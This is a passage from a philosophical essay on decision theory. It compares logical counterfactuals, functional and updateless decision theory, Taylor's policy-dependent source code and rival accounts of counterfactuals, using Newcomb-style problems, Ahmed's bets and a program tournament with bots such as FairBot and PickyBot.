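| Causal | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful functional | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent version with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent that takes only the larger box when it sees that box is full, and takes both otherwise, averages 99.01, while an agent that always takes both averages 2.

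Updateless causal decision theory resembles Barnett's policy-based theory. Under it, choosing a policy is enough for an agent to one-box, given a causal arrow from the policy to the prediction, but not enough for it to cooperate with a copy of itself. Causal theorists can dispute that arrow, as they can in Barnett's theory.

The formalism makes it easier to state what an opponent responds to. PickyBot's move would depend on a node for X's source code, which is upstream of the policy, so intervening on the policy would not affect PickyBot's move. FairBot's move would depend on the policy itself. However, whoever draws the graph must already know which node each opponent's move depends on.

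MacDermott and colleagues call this an epistemic problem for functional decision theory. A causal decision theorist could in principle learn the effects of an action by randomly assigning actions to similar agents, as long as the predictor could not foresee the assignment. But nobody yet knows what experiment would reveal the effects of changing an algorithm's output everywhere it is computed. They suggest that updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only observed correlations and seems to differ from functional decision theory only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoker's problem.

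### No rule for impossible suppositions

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that the required supposition makes sense. When mathematicians suppose something impossible in a proof, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If X reasons this way about an output it does not return, it can conclude that the opaque box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square.

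X could try to avoid this by assigning probabilities to outcomes under the supposition. Schwarz replies that X would presumably stay certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, and these imply that the supposition is false. X would then be certain of the axioms but not of something they imply, which breaks the ordinary laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce's representation theorem, which derives expected-utility maximisation from conditions on preference and belief, applies to their theory too. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

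Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians already reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs only a small part of a theory of such reasoning, enough to work out how a prediction of its action would change. This is a fair reply while X does not know its own output, and it fits Nesov's procedure. It is less convincing for an agent that already knows it will one-box and still has to evaluate two-boxing, because a mathematician who has seen a conjecture proved no longer treats its falsehood as possible.

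Schwarz also asks whether supposing that a function returns a different action in one problem changes what it returns in other problems. In the tournament, JustBot cooperates with X only if X provably cooperates with FairBot. If X's output against FairBot stays fixed, JustBot cooperates whatever X does against it, so X defects and gets 3. If supposing that X defects against JustBot also means supposing that it defects against FairBot, X values defecting at 1, so it cooperates and gets only 2. With TrollBot, which rewards cooperation with DefectBot, the same kind of assumption would lead X to cooperate and get 0. Limiting the supposition to one input avoids both mistakes, but a theorist has to justify the limit.

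Even with that limit, "everywhere the function is computed" can include events that nobody would ordinarily count as part of the decision. Schwarz imagines someone who knows that having children would make their life miserable, and who believes that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, this person would probably not exist. They would rather exist and be miserable, so the theory recommends having children. One reader objected that the story is inconsistent if every generation reasons identically and without error. Schwarz replied that he had not assumed perfect reliability.

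### No fact about which function a process runs

MacAskill objects that there is no fact about whether a physical predictor has run the agent's algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same algorithm if it marks positive numbers in that country. MacAskill holds that no further fact settles whether the algorithms are the same.

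Schweizer describes a family of "trivialization arguments", which claim that almost any complex physical system can be mapped onto almost any computation. MacAskill argues that if some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm under one of these mappings, supposing a different output would also mean supposing a different economy.

The objection has less force in the tournament. X and Y are texts in a programming language, whose rules determine what each text computes, and the game's code determines which output counts as cooperating. The two calculators are also less of a problem than they seem, because both displays depend on the same sum whether or not anyone calls the algorithms identical. Dai's logical consequences already covered subroutines whose output is related to S's but not equal to it. MacAskill expects the same indeterminacy to affect any account of this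 looser dependence. He may be right about brains and economies, but for programs the unsolved problem is how to specify what an analysis like FairBot's depends on.

He also objects that if a simple physical process gradually became something that models the agent, a small change would abruptly switch the theory's advice. But any theory that picks the option with the higher expected value switches its advice at some point, and an agent unsure whether a prediction depends on its output could weight the possibilities by their probability. Demski replies to the indeterminacy objection that other decision theories face the same problem. For example, evidential decision theory runs into trouble when an agent is a program that can prove too much about its own actions.

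In his best-known example, Bomb, MacAskill grants that the dependence is clear. An agent must take one of two boxes: Left, which contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, or Right, which costs $100. A predictor who simulated the agent put the bomb in Left because she predicted Right, and left a note saying so. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends Left because, if the agent's function returned "Left", there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill thinks that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one.

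Demski replies that the policy should be judged by the probabilities from before the agent saw the note. On that basis, taking Left is better unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^26. This answers the charge that the recommendation is arbitrary, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks those probabilities stopped mattering when the agent read the note.

A later essay, *Functional Decision Theory Not Even Wrong Also Wrong*, objects that followers of the theory would do badly in a world that tortured them for holding it. In this example, as in Schwarz's dinner, people are treated according to the theory they hold. A commenter answered that functional decision theory is meant to win in fair problems, where payoffs depend only on what agents do. Schwarz had already questioned this defence. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair by that standard, because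 the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. To call the problem fair, a supporter of functional decision theory has to assume that the contents depend on the agent's output, which causal decision theorists dispute.

### The three substitutions side by side

The last column of this table assumes that a proof about X's output changes with the output, and that X's outputs on other inputs stay fixed. In the table, code substitution uses constant programs without a sanity check, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem is always right.

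| | Output substitution | Code substitution | Logical counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | X's own action | X's action and the program Y reads | the output of X's code wherever it is computed or correctly predicted |
| What stays fixed | Y's move against the real X | Y's code | X's text, and whatever does not depend on its output |
| X maximises | U(a, Y(X)) | U(a, Y(A_a)) | U(a, y_a) |
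| Newcomb's problem | two boxes, gets 1 | one box, gets 100 | one box, gets 100 |
| Copy of X | defects, gets 1 | defects, gets 1 | cooperates, gets 2 |
| FairBot | defects, gets 1 | cooperates, gets 2 | cooperates, gets 2 |
| CliqueBot | defects, gets 1 | defects, gets 1 | defects, gets 1 |
| PickyBot | defects, gets 1 | cooperates, gets 0 | defects, gets 1 |
| LenientBot | defects, gets 3 | cooperates, gets 2 | defects, gets 3 |
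| TrollBot | defects, gets 1 | cooperates, gets 0 | defects, gets 1 |
| JustBot | defects, gets 1 | cooperates, gets 2 | defects, gets 3 |

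## Whether acting differently would mean having different code

A logical counterfactual keeps X's text fixed and supposes an output that this text cannot produce. We can suppose a different output without contradicting logic by supposing that X had different code. A deterministic program has only one output for a given input, so a machine that gets the same input and runs its program correctly can produce a different output only if it runs a different program. Jessica Taylor develops this idea in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) and calls it policy-dependent source code.

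### The robot that reads its own code

Taylor imagines a robot that studies physics, realises that it is a machine and finds that its source code is a program called "A". It believes it can go left or right, and it goes left. Later it runs A on the observations it had at the time and finds, unsurprisingly, that A outputs "left". The robot still wants to say that it could have gone right, and reasons as follows:

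1. If it could have gone right, then it does go right in some possible world with the same physics.
2. In that world it has made the same observations, including that its code is "A".
3. So in that world, A outputs "right" when given those observations.
4. But A's output on those observations is a fixed computation, and the result is "left".

The last two lines contradict each other. Supporters of logical counterfactuals accept this and look for a way to reason about such worlds, but Taylor rejects line 2:

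1. A policy assigns an action to every possible history of observations, and one program cannot implement two policies.
2. A robot that would go right after reading "A" has a different policy from the actual robot.
3. It therefore runs a different program, say B.
4. A robot that runs B and reads its own code sees "B", not "A".

No program in this argument returns an output that it could not return, so the robot doesn't need to reason about an impossible world.

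One reader thought the original contradiction was harmless as long as the robot kept its hypothetical scenarios separate from its beliefs about the real world. Taylor replied that the contradiction is inside the scenario. Anyone in that world could run A and get "left", although by assumption A outputs "right". Another reader said one can handle a false supposition either by adding it to all one's other beliefs and trying to contain the contradictions, or by first deleting the beliefs that conflict with it. Taylor's proposal takes the second approach and deletes the belief "my code is A".

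### Why the robot has to choose a whole policy

Suppose that program B goes right if it reads "A" but left if it reads "B". A robot that runs B will read "B" and go left. So when the robot supposes that it would go right on reading "A", it ends up considering a world in which it goes left. The response to "A" matters only because it helps determine which program the robot runs, so the robot also needs to know how the policy responds to "B" to work out what would happen. Because what the robot sees depends on its entire policy, including its responses to things it will never see, it has to compare complete policies instead of single actions. This is why Taylor considers updateless decision theory the natural partner for her proposal.

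The proposal gives up the usual assumption that what an agent has seen so far depends only on what it has done so far. The robot read its code before it chose, yet the code varies with the choice. Earlier events would also have to differ, because if the robot ran B, its programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to write it. Taylor expects the chain to end in different initial conditions, laws of physics or random events, or in a different answer to which agent one is.

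In the tournament, let C_p be the code that X would have if its policy were p. X then chooses the p that maximises

U(C_p(Y), Y(C_p)).

This is the programmer's calculation, done by a program that is already running. Code substitution is the special case in which every C_p is a constant program and nothing changes except what Y reads. If Y is a copy of X, code substitution leaves the copy's code alone, so the copy defects against both constant programs. In Taylor's version, the change is made when the programmer writes X, so if somebody copied X after that, the copy has the new code too. A policy of cooperating is then worth 2 and a policy of defecting is worth 1, so X cooperates.

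Taylor argues that her proposal also prevents spurious counterfactuals. In the 1-or-10 game, the bad reasoning began with a proof that X outputs a. Under policy-dependent source code, X can accept this proof without needing the chicken rule, because the proof concerns only the code X actually has. X evaluates b by considering code that outputs b, and that code would get 10.

Taylor has another objection to logical counterfactuals besides their incoherence. Suppose an agent knows that it was built to maximise some quantity, and that going left clearly does so. If it went right, there would be three possible explanations: going right maximises the quantity after all, the agent maximises something else, or it isn't a maximiser. A logical counterfactual keeps the agent's code fixed, which leaves only the first explanation, the one Taylor finds strangest. She concedes that her own proposal doesn't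 determine which program would replace the real one. Abram Demski's objections concern the problems that arise when replacing the program also means a very different world.

### No fact about what would have happened

Until shortly before she wrote the post, Taylor held a different view, counterfactual nonrealism, which says there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. There is only the sequence of actions it takes and observations it makes. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can still consider what follows if it does a or b. It then takes the action with the highest guaranteed expected payoff.

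The conditionals in this view are the "if P then Q" of standard logic, which are true whenever P is false. They are useful only while the agent is undecided. Before X has settled on an output in the 1-or-10 game, "if X outputs a, it gets 1" is informative. Once X has output b, "if X outputs a, it gets a million" is also true. An observer with a faster computer may work out X's output before X does, and then has no informative conditional for judging whether X is choosing well. Taylor calls this a kind of relativism and considers it the view's main fault. Under this view, X is also vulnerable to spurious counterfactuals if it becomes certain of its action too early.

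The two views can lead to different actions. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor flips a fair coin and rewards the agent on tails if it would have paid $100 on heads. After seeing heads, a nonrealist agent refuses to pay, because paying now would lose it $100 and gain it nothing. If the predictor is perfect and the reward is $10,000, a policy of paying earns $4,950 on average, so an agent that evaluates whole policies pays.

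### Being a different kind of agent

In his comments on functional decision theory, Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to suppose something mathematically false. It could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses a in this problem". Some possible agents do choose a, so this supposition could have been true. Those agents may not follow functional decision theory, but Schwarz doesn't see why that should matter. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume that the agent is certain which theory it follows and must hold this fixed whatever it supposes.

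This supposition is less specific than Taylor's because it changes what kind of agent X is without specifying X's code, and many programs belong to the same kind. It is specific enough for a predictor that responds only to outputs, but PickyBot treats two programs of the same kind differently if their texts differ.

Schwarz finds this supposition perfectly intelligible but thinks it is the wrong one to act on. He imagines somebody who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, just once. If this person were the kind who doesn't pay, the blackmailer would probably have left them alone. Schwarz accepts this but asks why it is relevant, since the person is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be.

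### Counterfactuals that run backwards

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, discusses an example of Frank Jackson's that helps explain this position. Someone who is not suicidal looks out of a tenth-floor window at the concrete below. They could reasonably say "if I had jumped, I would have been killed". They could also say "if I had jumped, it would have been because someone had put up a safety net". Both remarks make sense, but they can't both be true on the same reading.

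Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, explains the difference by what we hold fixed in each remark. In the first, we hold fixed the absence of a net and follow the effects of jumping. In the second, we hold fixed the speaker's wish to live and work out what must have led to the jump. Philosophers call the second kind of reasoning backtracking. It would be a disastrous guide to action, because anyone who relied on it would conclude that jumping is safe.

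To say "If X had cooperated, its code would have been different" is also to reason from an act back to its causes. A causal decision theorist can therefore agree with Taylor that the statement is true on one reading, but reply that decisions should be based on the other reading.

David Lewis gave the best-known account of that other reading. He evaluated counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but not C. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature settle every act, so a world in which the agent acts differently must depart from the actual past or the actual laws. On Lewis's account, the closest such worlds match the actual past until shortly before the act, when a small miracle occurs, meaning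 a local event that breaks the actual laws. Everything afterwards obeys those laws. Arif Ahmed illustrates this in *Causal Decision Theory is false* with Richard Nixon and the button on his washing machine. If Nixon had pressed it, one neuron in his brain might have fired that actually did not, and his clothes would have been ready an hour later.

For X, this means history runs as it did until just before X produces its output, by which point Y has read X's real code. Then a bit flips in X's processor and the machine returns a. Y makes the same move as before, so the payoff is U(a, Y(X)), as in output substitution.

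This world is as coherent as Taylor's. It breaks a law of physics but not a law of logic, because a malfunctioning machine doesn't compute what its program specifies. Something similar could happen in the tournament without faulty hardware if the organiser gave Y the text of X but ran the constant program A_a in X's place. So X can have the same code in a coherent world where something else is output on its behalf. A different output requires different code only if the machine correctly runs the same text that Y reads, and causal decision theorists are willing to break that connection.

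### Changing the causes and keeping the equations

Some accounts of counterfactuals do allow changes to the causes of the act. Vandenburgh's *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals* compares two kinds of intervention using a firing squad. If a court orders an execution, the captain signals, and two shooters fire if they see the signal. The prisoner dies if either fires. In fact the court gives no order.

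Judea Pearl's and Vandenburgh's methods give different accounts of what would have happened if the left-hand shooter had fired. Pearl's method replaces the rule for that shooter with "fires" and leaves the causes of the shot as they were. The captain still has not signalled and the other shooter does not fire, but the prisoner dies. Vandenburgh keeps all the rules and changes only exogenous variables, whose values the model doesn't explain. The only one here is the court's order. The shooter could have fired only if the court had given the order, so the captain signalled and both shooters fired.

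The result depends on which exogenous variables the model contains. Suppose the left-hand shooter might also fire on a private impulse. The model then has two minimal ways to make that shooter fire, a court order or an impulse, and Vandenburgh counts a counterfactual as true only if it holds under both. The prisoner still dies in both cases, but it is no longer true that the captain would have signalled.

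A game between X and FairBot works the same way. Suppose that X defects, and that the only exogenous variable is the code the programmer submits. For X to cooperate, the programmer must have submitted code that cooperates. If FairBot could prove that this code cooperates, it would have cooperated too, and X would have got 2. If the model also includes a variable for hardware faults, X could instead cooperate because of a fault while FairBot still defects, and X would get 0. Neither "FairBot would have cooperated" nor "FairBot would have defected" is then true. Vandenburgh's theory gives a precise sense in which a change of code is a legitimate intervention, but it is a theory of when counterfactual sentences are true, and it doesn't specify which variables X should include when deciding what to do.

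### Ahmed's bet on the past

Ahmed devised a betting problem in which holding the past fixed looks like a mistake. Suzie believes that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does, and that she is still free in the sense that decision theory should advise her. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she will now lower her hand. She accepts one of two bets by raising or lowering her hand.

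| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie raises her hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Suzie lowers her hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Nothing Suzie does can affect the state of the world 10 million years ago. Raising her hand is better by $9 whether P is true or false, so causal decision theory recommends it. But she knows in advance that if she raises her hand, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. A bookmaker could offer the bet repeatedly and take as much money as they liked from anyone who followed the theory.

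P is a fact from before the choice that matches whatever the agent does, so it works like an infallible reading of X's code. Ahmed considers the objection that his case is therefore just Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, which causal decision theorists have come to accept. He replies that many thoughtful people take both boxes even then, whereas everybody he asked, in seminars and in pubs, preferred to lower their hand. The causal decision theorists among them denied that their theory recommends otherwise. This evidence is informal, but it suggests that the intuition is widely shared. Ahmed adds that belief in determinism is much less fanciful than belief in a perfect predictor.

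Another objection is that Suzie's action does affect the past, because causes are whatever an agent can use to control something else. Ahmed answers that every action would then cause all of its own causes, and he doubts that a theory with this result is still about causation.

Rejecting determinism doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose the laws make some past fact Q only 80% likely to be true if Suzie lowers her hand, and 80% likely to be false if she raises it. Raising pays $3 if Q is true and costs $1 if Q is false, while lowering pays $1 if Q is true and costs $3 if Q is false. Raising is still better whether or not Q is true. But raising has a 20% chance of winning $3 and an 80% chance of losing $1, so it loses 20 cents on average, while lowering gains 20 cents on average.

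In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz objects to Ahmed's first description of the bet, as one on whether the past causes the agent to lower their hand. That can be true only if the hand goes down, so it isn't clear that its truth is beyond the agent's control. Ahmed's exact version avoids this problem because P depends only on the state of the world at the ancient date, and would be true in any world that shared that state, even one without Suzie. The objection still counts against the poll if the people Ahmed asked were responding to the informal version.

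### Bets on the laws

Ahmed's other case is a problem for Lewis's miracles. In Dorr's version, Alice is very confident, on good evidence, that a certain deterministic law is true. She can affirm or deny it, and she cares only about speaking the truth. Suppose the law is true and she affirms it. If she had denied it with the past unchanged, the law would have been broken, so her denial would have been true. By her own calculation, a denial is therefore at least as likely to be true as an affirmation, and more likely if she thinks the law might be false whatever she does. So causal decision theory with Lewis's counterfactuals recommends denying the law, however strong her evidence for it is.

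Dorr concludes that the laws should stay fixed and the past should vary. If Suzie had acted differently, the world would have been slightly different all the way back to the beginning. To show the problem with holding the past fixed instead, he imagines Frank, who has spent his career defending a deterministic law. On that view, Frank could avoid regretting any foolish act by telling himself that his life's work would have been mistaken if he had not done it.

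Lewis worried that small differences in the distant past would grow into large ones long before the act. Dorr replies that in our best deterministic theories, a small enough change to the initial state keeps the world as similar as one likes for as long as one likes. Historical facts that people ordinarily rely on, such as whether there is a safety net under the window, can therefore stay the same.

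For the same reason, Dorr's view does not support changing X's code. A microscopic difference in the early universe could, without breaking any law of nature, cause a stray particle to strike X's processor today and change its output. X's code and Y's move would stay the same. Dorr allows the past to vary as far back as it goes and still favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Taylor needs differences large enough that the programmers write a different program.

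### What to hold fixed

Gallow describes two choices on which these views differ. Each is between a plain bet that pays $10 or nothing and a long shot that pays $1 or $11.

- Betting on a miracle: the agent is certain that no law of nature is ever broken. The long shot pays $11 only if one is.
- Betting on the initial conditions: the agent is certain what the initial conditions of the universe were. The long shot pays $11 only if they were different.

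The plain bet seems right in both cases, since the agent is certain to get $10 from it and only $1 from the long shot. But on Lewis's account, an agent who takes the plain bet on a miracle has to think that if they had taken the long shot, there would have been a miracle and they would have got $11. An agent who takes the long shot has to think that the plain bet would have paid nothing. So whichever bet the agent takes, they have to think the long shot pays more. On Dorr's account, the same is true of the bet on the initial conditions.

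Gallow wants to hold both the laws and the initial conditions fixed, because a choice has no causal influence on either. Together they entail the actual choice, so holding them fixed seems to rule out supposing that the agent chose differently. He avoids the contradiction by rejecting the standard rule that if two things would each have been true, then so would whatever they jointly imply. On his view, if the agent had chosen differently, the laws would still have held and the initial conditions would have been the same, but it doesn't follow that the agent would have chosen as before. No single possible world combines those laws and initial conditions with a different choice.

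Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep Lewis's counterfactuals but ignore some of them. Their selective causal decision theory has three steps:

1. For each act, set aside any state in which the agent knows that the act would break a law of nature.
2. Rescale the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. Choose the act with the highest expected payoff.

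In Suzie's case, the theory excludes the possibilities where she raises her hand and P is true, or lowers it and P is false. Raising is then worth −$1 and lowering $1, so she lowers her hand. Sandgren and Williamson exclude these possibilities because, they say, it is futile to try to bring about something the laws rule out. They deny that this treats acts as evidence, and their theory still recommends taking both boxes in an ordinary Newcomb's problem.

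The next table applies each view to the three bets. Gallow's entry for Suzie assumes that his rule keeps P fixed, as it keeps other facts about the distant past fixed.

| View | What it holds fixed | Suzie's bet | Bet on a miracle | Bet on the initial conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | the past until shortly before the act | raises, loses $1 | long shot, gets $1 | plain bet, gets $10 |
| Dorr | the laws, and the past approximately | lowers, wins $1 | plain bet, gets $10 | long shot, gets $1 |
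| Gallow | the laws and the past, each separately | raises, loses $1 | plain bet, gets $10 | plain bet, gets $10 |
| Sandgren and Williamson | the past, setting aside known violations of law | lowers, wins $1 | plain bet, gets $10 | plain bet, gets $10 |
| Evidential decision theory | nothing apart from what the agent believes given the act | lowers, wins $1 | plain bet, gets $10 | plain bet, gets $10 |

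Under Taylor's proposal, Suzie should lower her hand, because the causes of her action would have been different if she had raised it. Of the other two bets, the proposal fails the one on a miracle if the chain of differences ends in different laws, and the other if the chain ends in different initial conditions. Taylor expects her view to have much in common with evidential decision theory, since both treat what sort of agent one is as depending on what one does. It may also share that theory's trouble with the case of the smoker and the gene.

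### Other replies

Some causal decision theorists deny that Suzie has a decision to make. According to Sandgren and Williamson, Howard Sobel held that an agent in such a case cannot consistently think that both acts are open. James Joyce argues more cautiously that an agent who frames a problem so that each state entails a single act is trying to find out what they will do, not choosing. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a problem in which each state rules out only one of three acts:

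| | State 1, rules out A | State 2, rules out B | State 3, rules out C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Two of the acts are possible in each state, so this is a real decision even by Joyce's standard. But A would pay 100 only in the state where A is impossible. An agent who gives weight to that outcome may choose A and be certain to get nothing, while B and C each pay 10 whenever they are possible. This is a good reason to set aside particular outcomes like this one instead of refusing to give advice.

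Their theory has its own difficulties when the opponent is a program. Suppose X is certain that it faces an exact copy and that both machines run correctly. X then knows that defecting while the copy cooperates would break the laws governing the machines. If the selective theory sets aside both mismatched outcomes, X compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. If X allows even a tiny chance of a hardware fault, a strict version of the theory restores the mismatched outcomes and X defects. Sandgren and Williamson discuss a looser version that ignores outcomes the agent is merely very confident would break a law, but any threshold for that confidence looks arbitrary. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, also doubts that the theory can secure two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem.

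Hedden, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), distinguishes what an act causes from what would be true if the agent did it. Under determinism, either the laws or the past would have been different if the agent had acted differently, though the act would not have caused the difference. Hedden thinks agents should base their decisions on what would be true. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the founders of causal decision theory relied on counterfactuals all along and disagreed only about how to interpret them. Under either name, the advice to Suzie still depends on whether the laws or the past would have been different.

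Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* argues that no single way of supposing that an act is performed can handle both of his cases, one of which is a bet on the laws of nature. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2024) defends the theory by treating laws as predictors. Her reply relies on the fact that an act's value can change as the agent becomes more confident of choosing it, and she denies that a causal decision theorist must use causal supposition in both of Elga's problems. Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) attributes the problem to the usual semantics for counterfactuals, under which a deterministic law would be false if anyone had acted differently. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* makes the theory depend on context. None of these replies requires the agent to suppose that it is a different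 agent.

### Whether coherence is enough

Taylor's argument shows that a change of code is a coherent supposition, and logical counterfactuals have no comparable defence. But coherence doesn't make it the right supposition to use when choosing. It is also coherent to suppose that if someone had jumped out of the window, there would have been a net below, but that is no reason to jump. Output substitution also describes a coherent world, in which X's machine misfires after Y has read its code. And a useful supposition may not need to describe a single coherent world, since Gallow's does not and still leads to good choices in both of his bets.

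Ahmed's bet supports Taylor in a different way. The person at the window can see that there is no net, whatever they decide, whereas Suzie cannot see whether P is true but is certain that it will match her choice. If X faces an opponent that analyses programs perfectly, it is more like Suzie. When it holds Y's move fixed and varies its own, its calculation includes payoffs that it knows it will not get. That is a reason to let Y's move vary with X's output, but not necessarily to change X's code, because Sandgren and Williamson's theory can exclude the mismatched outcomes without changing the code.

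When an opponent reads the program's text, requiring a coherent world doesn't determine what a change of code would lead to. Suppose X considers cooperating with PickyBot. In one coherent world, the programmer submitted CooperateBot, and X's side gets 2. In another, the programmer submitted X with one line changed so that it cooperates with PickyBot, and X's side gets 0. Defecting yields 1, so X should cooperate if the first world is what would follow from cooperating, and defect if the second is.

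## Which program should be put in the agent's place

Taylor's proposal lets X suppose that it has different code, but many programs output any given action. Against PickyBot, the right move depended on which of these programs X considered. A reader of her post raised this objection, and Taylor agreed that her proposal doesn't fully specify which program to substitute. She thought this makes no difference in most decision problems, and that in others one can assume a family of programs, but she accepted that a theoretical problem remains.

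There are three main candidates:

- The constant program A_a outputs a against everyone.
- The one-exception program E_a outputs a against Y and runs X's code against everyone else.
- The most probable program is the one X would most likely have had, given that it outputs a against Y.

Suppose Y is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with its own exact text. X is not a CliqueBot. The other entries in the tournament are 70 DefectBots, 20 CliqueBots and 10 CooperateBots, and X uses them as a guide to what programmers write. X values cooperating as follows:

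1. The constant program is CooperateBot. Y defects against it, so cooperating is worth 0.
2. The one-exception program doesn't have CliqueBot's text either, so cooperating is again worth 0.
3. Of the 30 entries that cooperate with CliqueBot, 20 are CliqueBots. The most probable program is therefore CliqueBot, and cooperating is worth 2.

Defecting is worth 1 in each case. X defects if it uses either of the first two programs and cooperates if it uses the third. But Y still reads X's real text, so X gets 0 by cooperating. Averaging over all 30 entries leads to the same mistake, since cooperating is then worth 2 × 20/30, or about 1.33.

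### Adding one exception

The one-exception program comes from a reader's reply to Taylor's story about the robot whose code is A. The reader suggested that in the world where the robot goes right, its code is the same as A except that it goes right in this situation. Taylor accepted this as the version of her proposal that changes the code least.

The reader derived the idea from Judea Pearl's twin networks. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes how to build one:

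1. Duplicate the causal model, so that one half represents the real world and the other the counterfactual world.
2. Intervene on the variable of interest in the counterfactual half.
3. Compute the outcome in that half, given what one has observed in the real half.

The two halves share their background variables, so everything the change doesn't affect is the same in both. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) describes the same method for logic programs, where the intervention changes rules in the counterfactual half.

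The method works for whichever variable one changes, so twin networks don't determine whether X should suppose a different output or different code. If the variable is X's output, Y still reads X's real code in the counterfactual half, and the payoff is U(a, Y(X)), as in output substitution. Getting the reader's result requires changing the code and letting Y read the new version, which gives U(a, Y(E_a)). The logic-program method also requires the original program to have a unique model, which is guaranteed if its rules contain no cycles. Two programs that predict each other can easily form a cycle, which is why the game of going left or right had two consistent outcomes.

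The one-exception program does solve an earlier problem. X could not distinguish LenientBot from FairBot because it never evaluated a program that resembles X but defects, and E_D is such a program. The next table compares the two kinds of replacement, assuming that every program finds the proofs it needs. In each pair of values, the first is for cooperating and the second is for defecting.

| Opponent Y | Values with constant programs | X gets | Values with one-exception programs | X gets |
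|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 / 1 | 2 | 2 / 1 | 2 |
| CliqueBot | 0 / 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 |
| PickyBot | 2 / 1 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 |
| LenientBot | 2 / 1 | 2 | 2 / 3 | 3 |
| TrollBot | 2 / 1 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 |
| JustBot | 2 / 1 | 2 | 2 / 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 0 / 1 | 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 |

The difference is clearest with PrudentBot, which defects against CooperateBot but cooperates with E_C, because E_C, like X, defects against DefectBot. In the first six rows, the one-exception program gets X the same payoffs as the logical counterfactual did, without requiring any program to return an output it cannot return.

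Putting E_C or E_D in X's place does not get X to cooperate with a copy of itself. Both programs follow X's ordinary rules against every opponent except X, with which E_C cooperates and E_D defects. The copy decides how to treat each of them by considering what would happen if other programs replaced its own code. The exception for X doesn't apply to those replacements, so the copy makes the same move against E_C and E_D, and X does better by defecting. X cooperates only if it assumes that the exception was added before the copy was made, so that the copy has it too.

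An opponent can also react to the exception itself. Suppose Y copies the move it predicts X will make, but defects against any program that contains an exception for Y. X calculates that it would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it defects and gets 1. X's real code contains no such exception, so it would have got 2 by cooperating. It would have cooperated if it had evaluated constant programs instead. Taylor herself called inserting exceptions a "stupid" way to evaluate the counterfactual, one that could be penalized in a problem like Troll Bridge.

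Using the one-exception program also leaves unexplained why the programmer wrote different code. This unexplained change is like Lewis's small miracle, except that it happens while the programmer is typing instead of in X's processor.

### The most probable program

If we ask which program X would most probably have had, we avoid unexplained edits, because the programmers' reasons change along with the code. Demski's main objection to Taylor is about how much else changes.

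He imagines an agent that repeatedly chooses between left and right. Left always pays 10 and right would pay 5. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine having code that goes right despite a lifetime of learning that left is better. The most probable world with such an agent in it may be very different from the real one. Perhaps agents that fail this test exist mainly in worlds where the test almost never comes up. In those worlds, going right is unlikely to pay 5 and might well pay 100. The agent would then go right and get 5 instead of 10.

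Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals have a similar problem, because it is also strange to suppose that the known code of an optimiser goes right when left is obviously best. An agent that intends to go right on the hundredth turn should expect to find that its code is not a pure optimiser.

Demski felt that she had missed his point, which was that the attractions of that other world have little to do with the present choice. He gave a more detailed example:

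1. For each number N, imagine an agent with a hard-coded exception. Once it has played at least N turns, it goes right whenever it has gone right at most 1/N of the time.
2. The worlds that produce such agents are a bit wild, so their rewards vary a lot. Say that 10% of them are much better than anything achievable in the real world.
3. By about N = 10, one of these agents is likely to live in a very good world.
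4. Once the real agent has gone left on more than 90% of its turns, that agent's exception applies. Going right now looks very good, because it is what the lucky agent would do.
5. The real agent goes right until it has gone left on less than 90% of its turns. It then goes back to left until the exception applies again.

The agent therefore never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time. With payoffs of 10 and 5, it averages about 9.5 per turn instead of 10. It copies the lucky agent because doing anything else would prove that it is not that agent. Demski said that this outcome was far from obvious and that he was being loose about how such an agent might reason.

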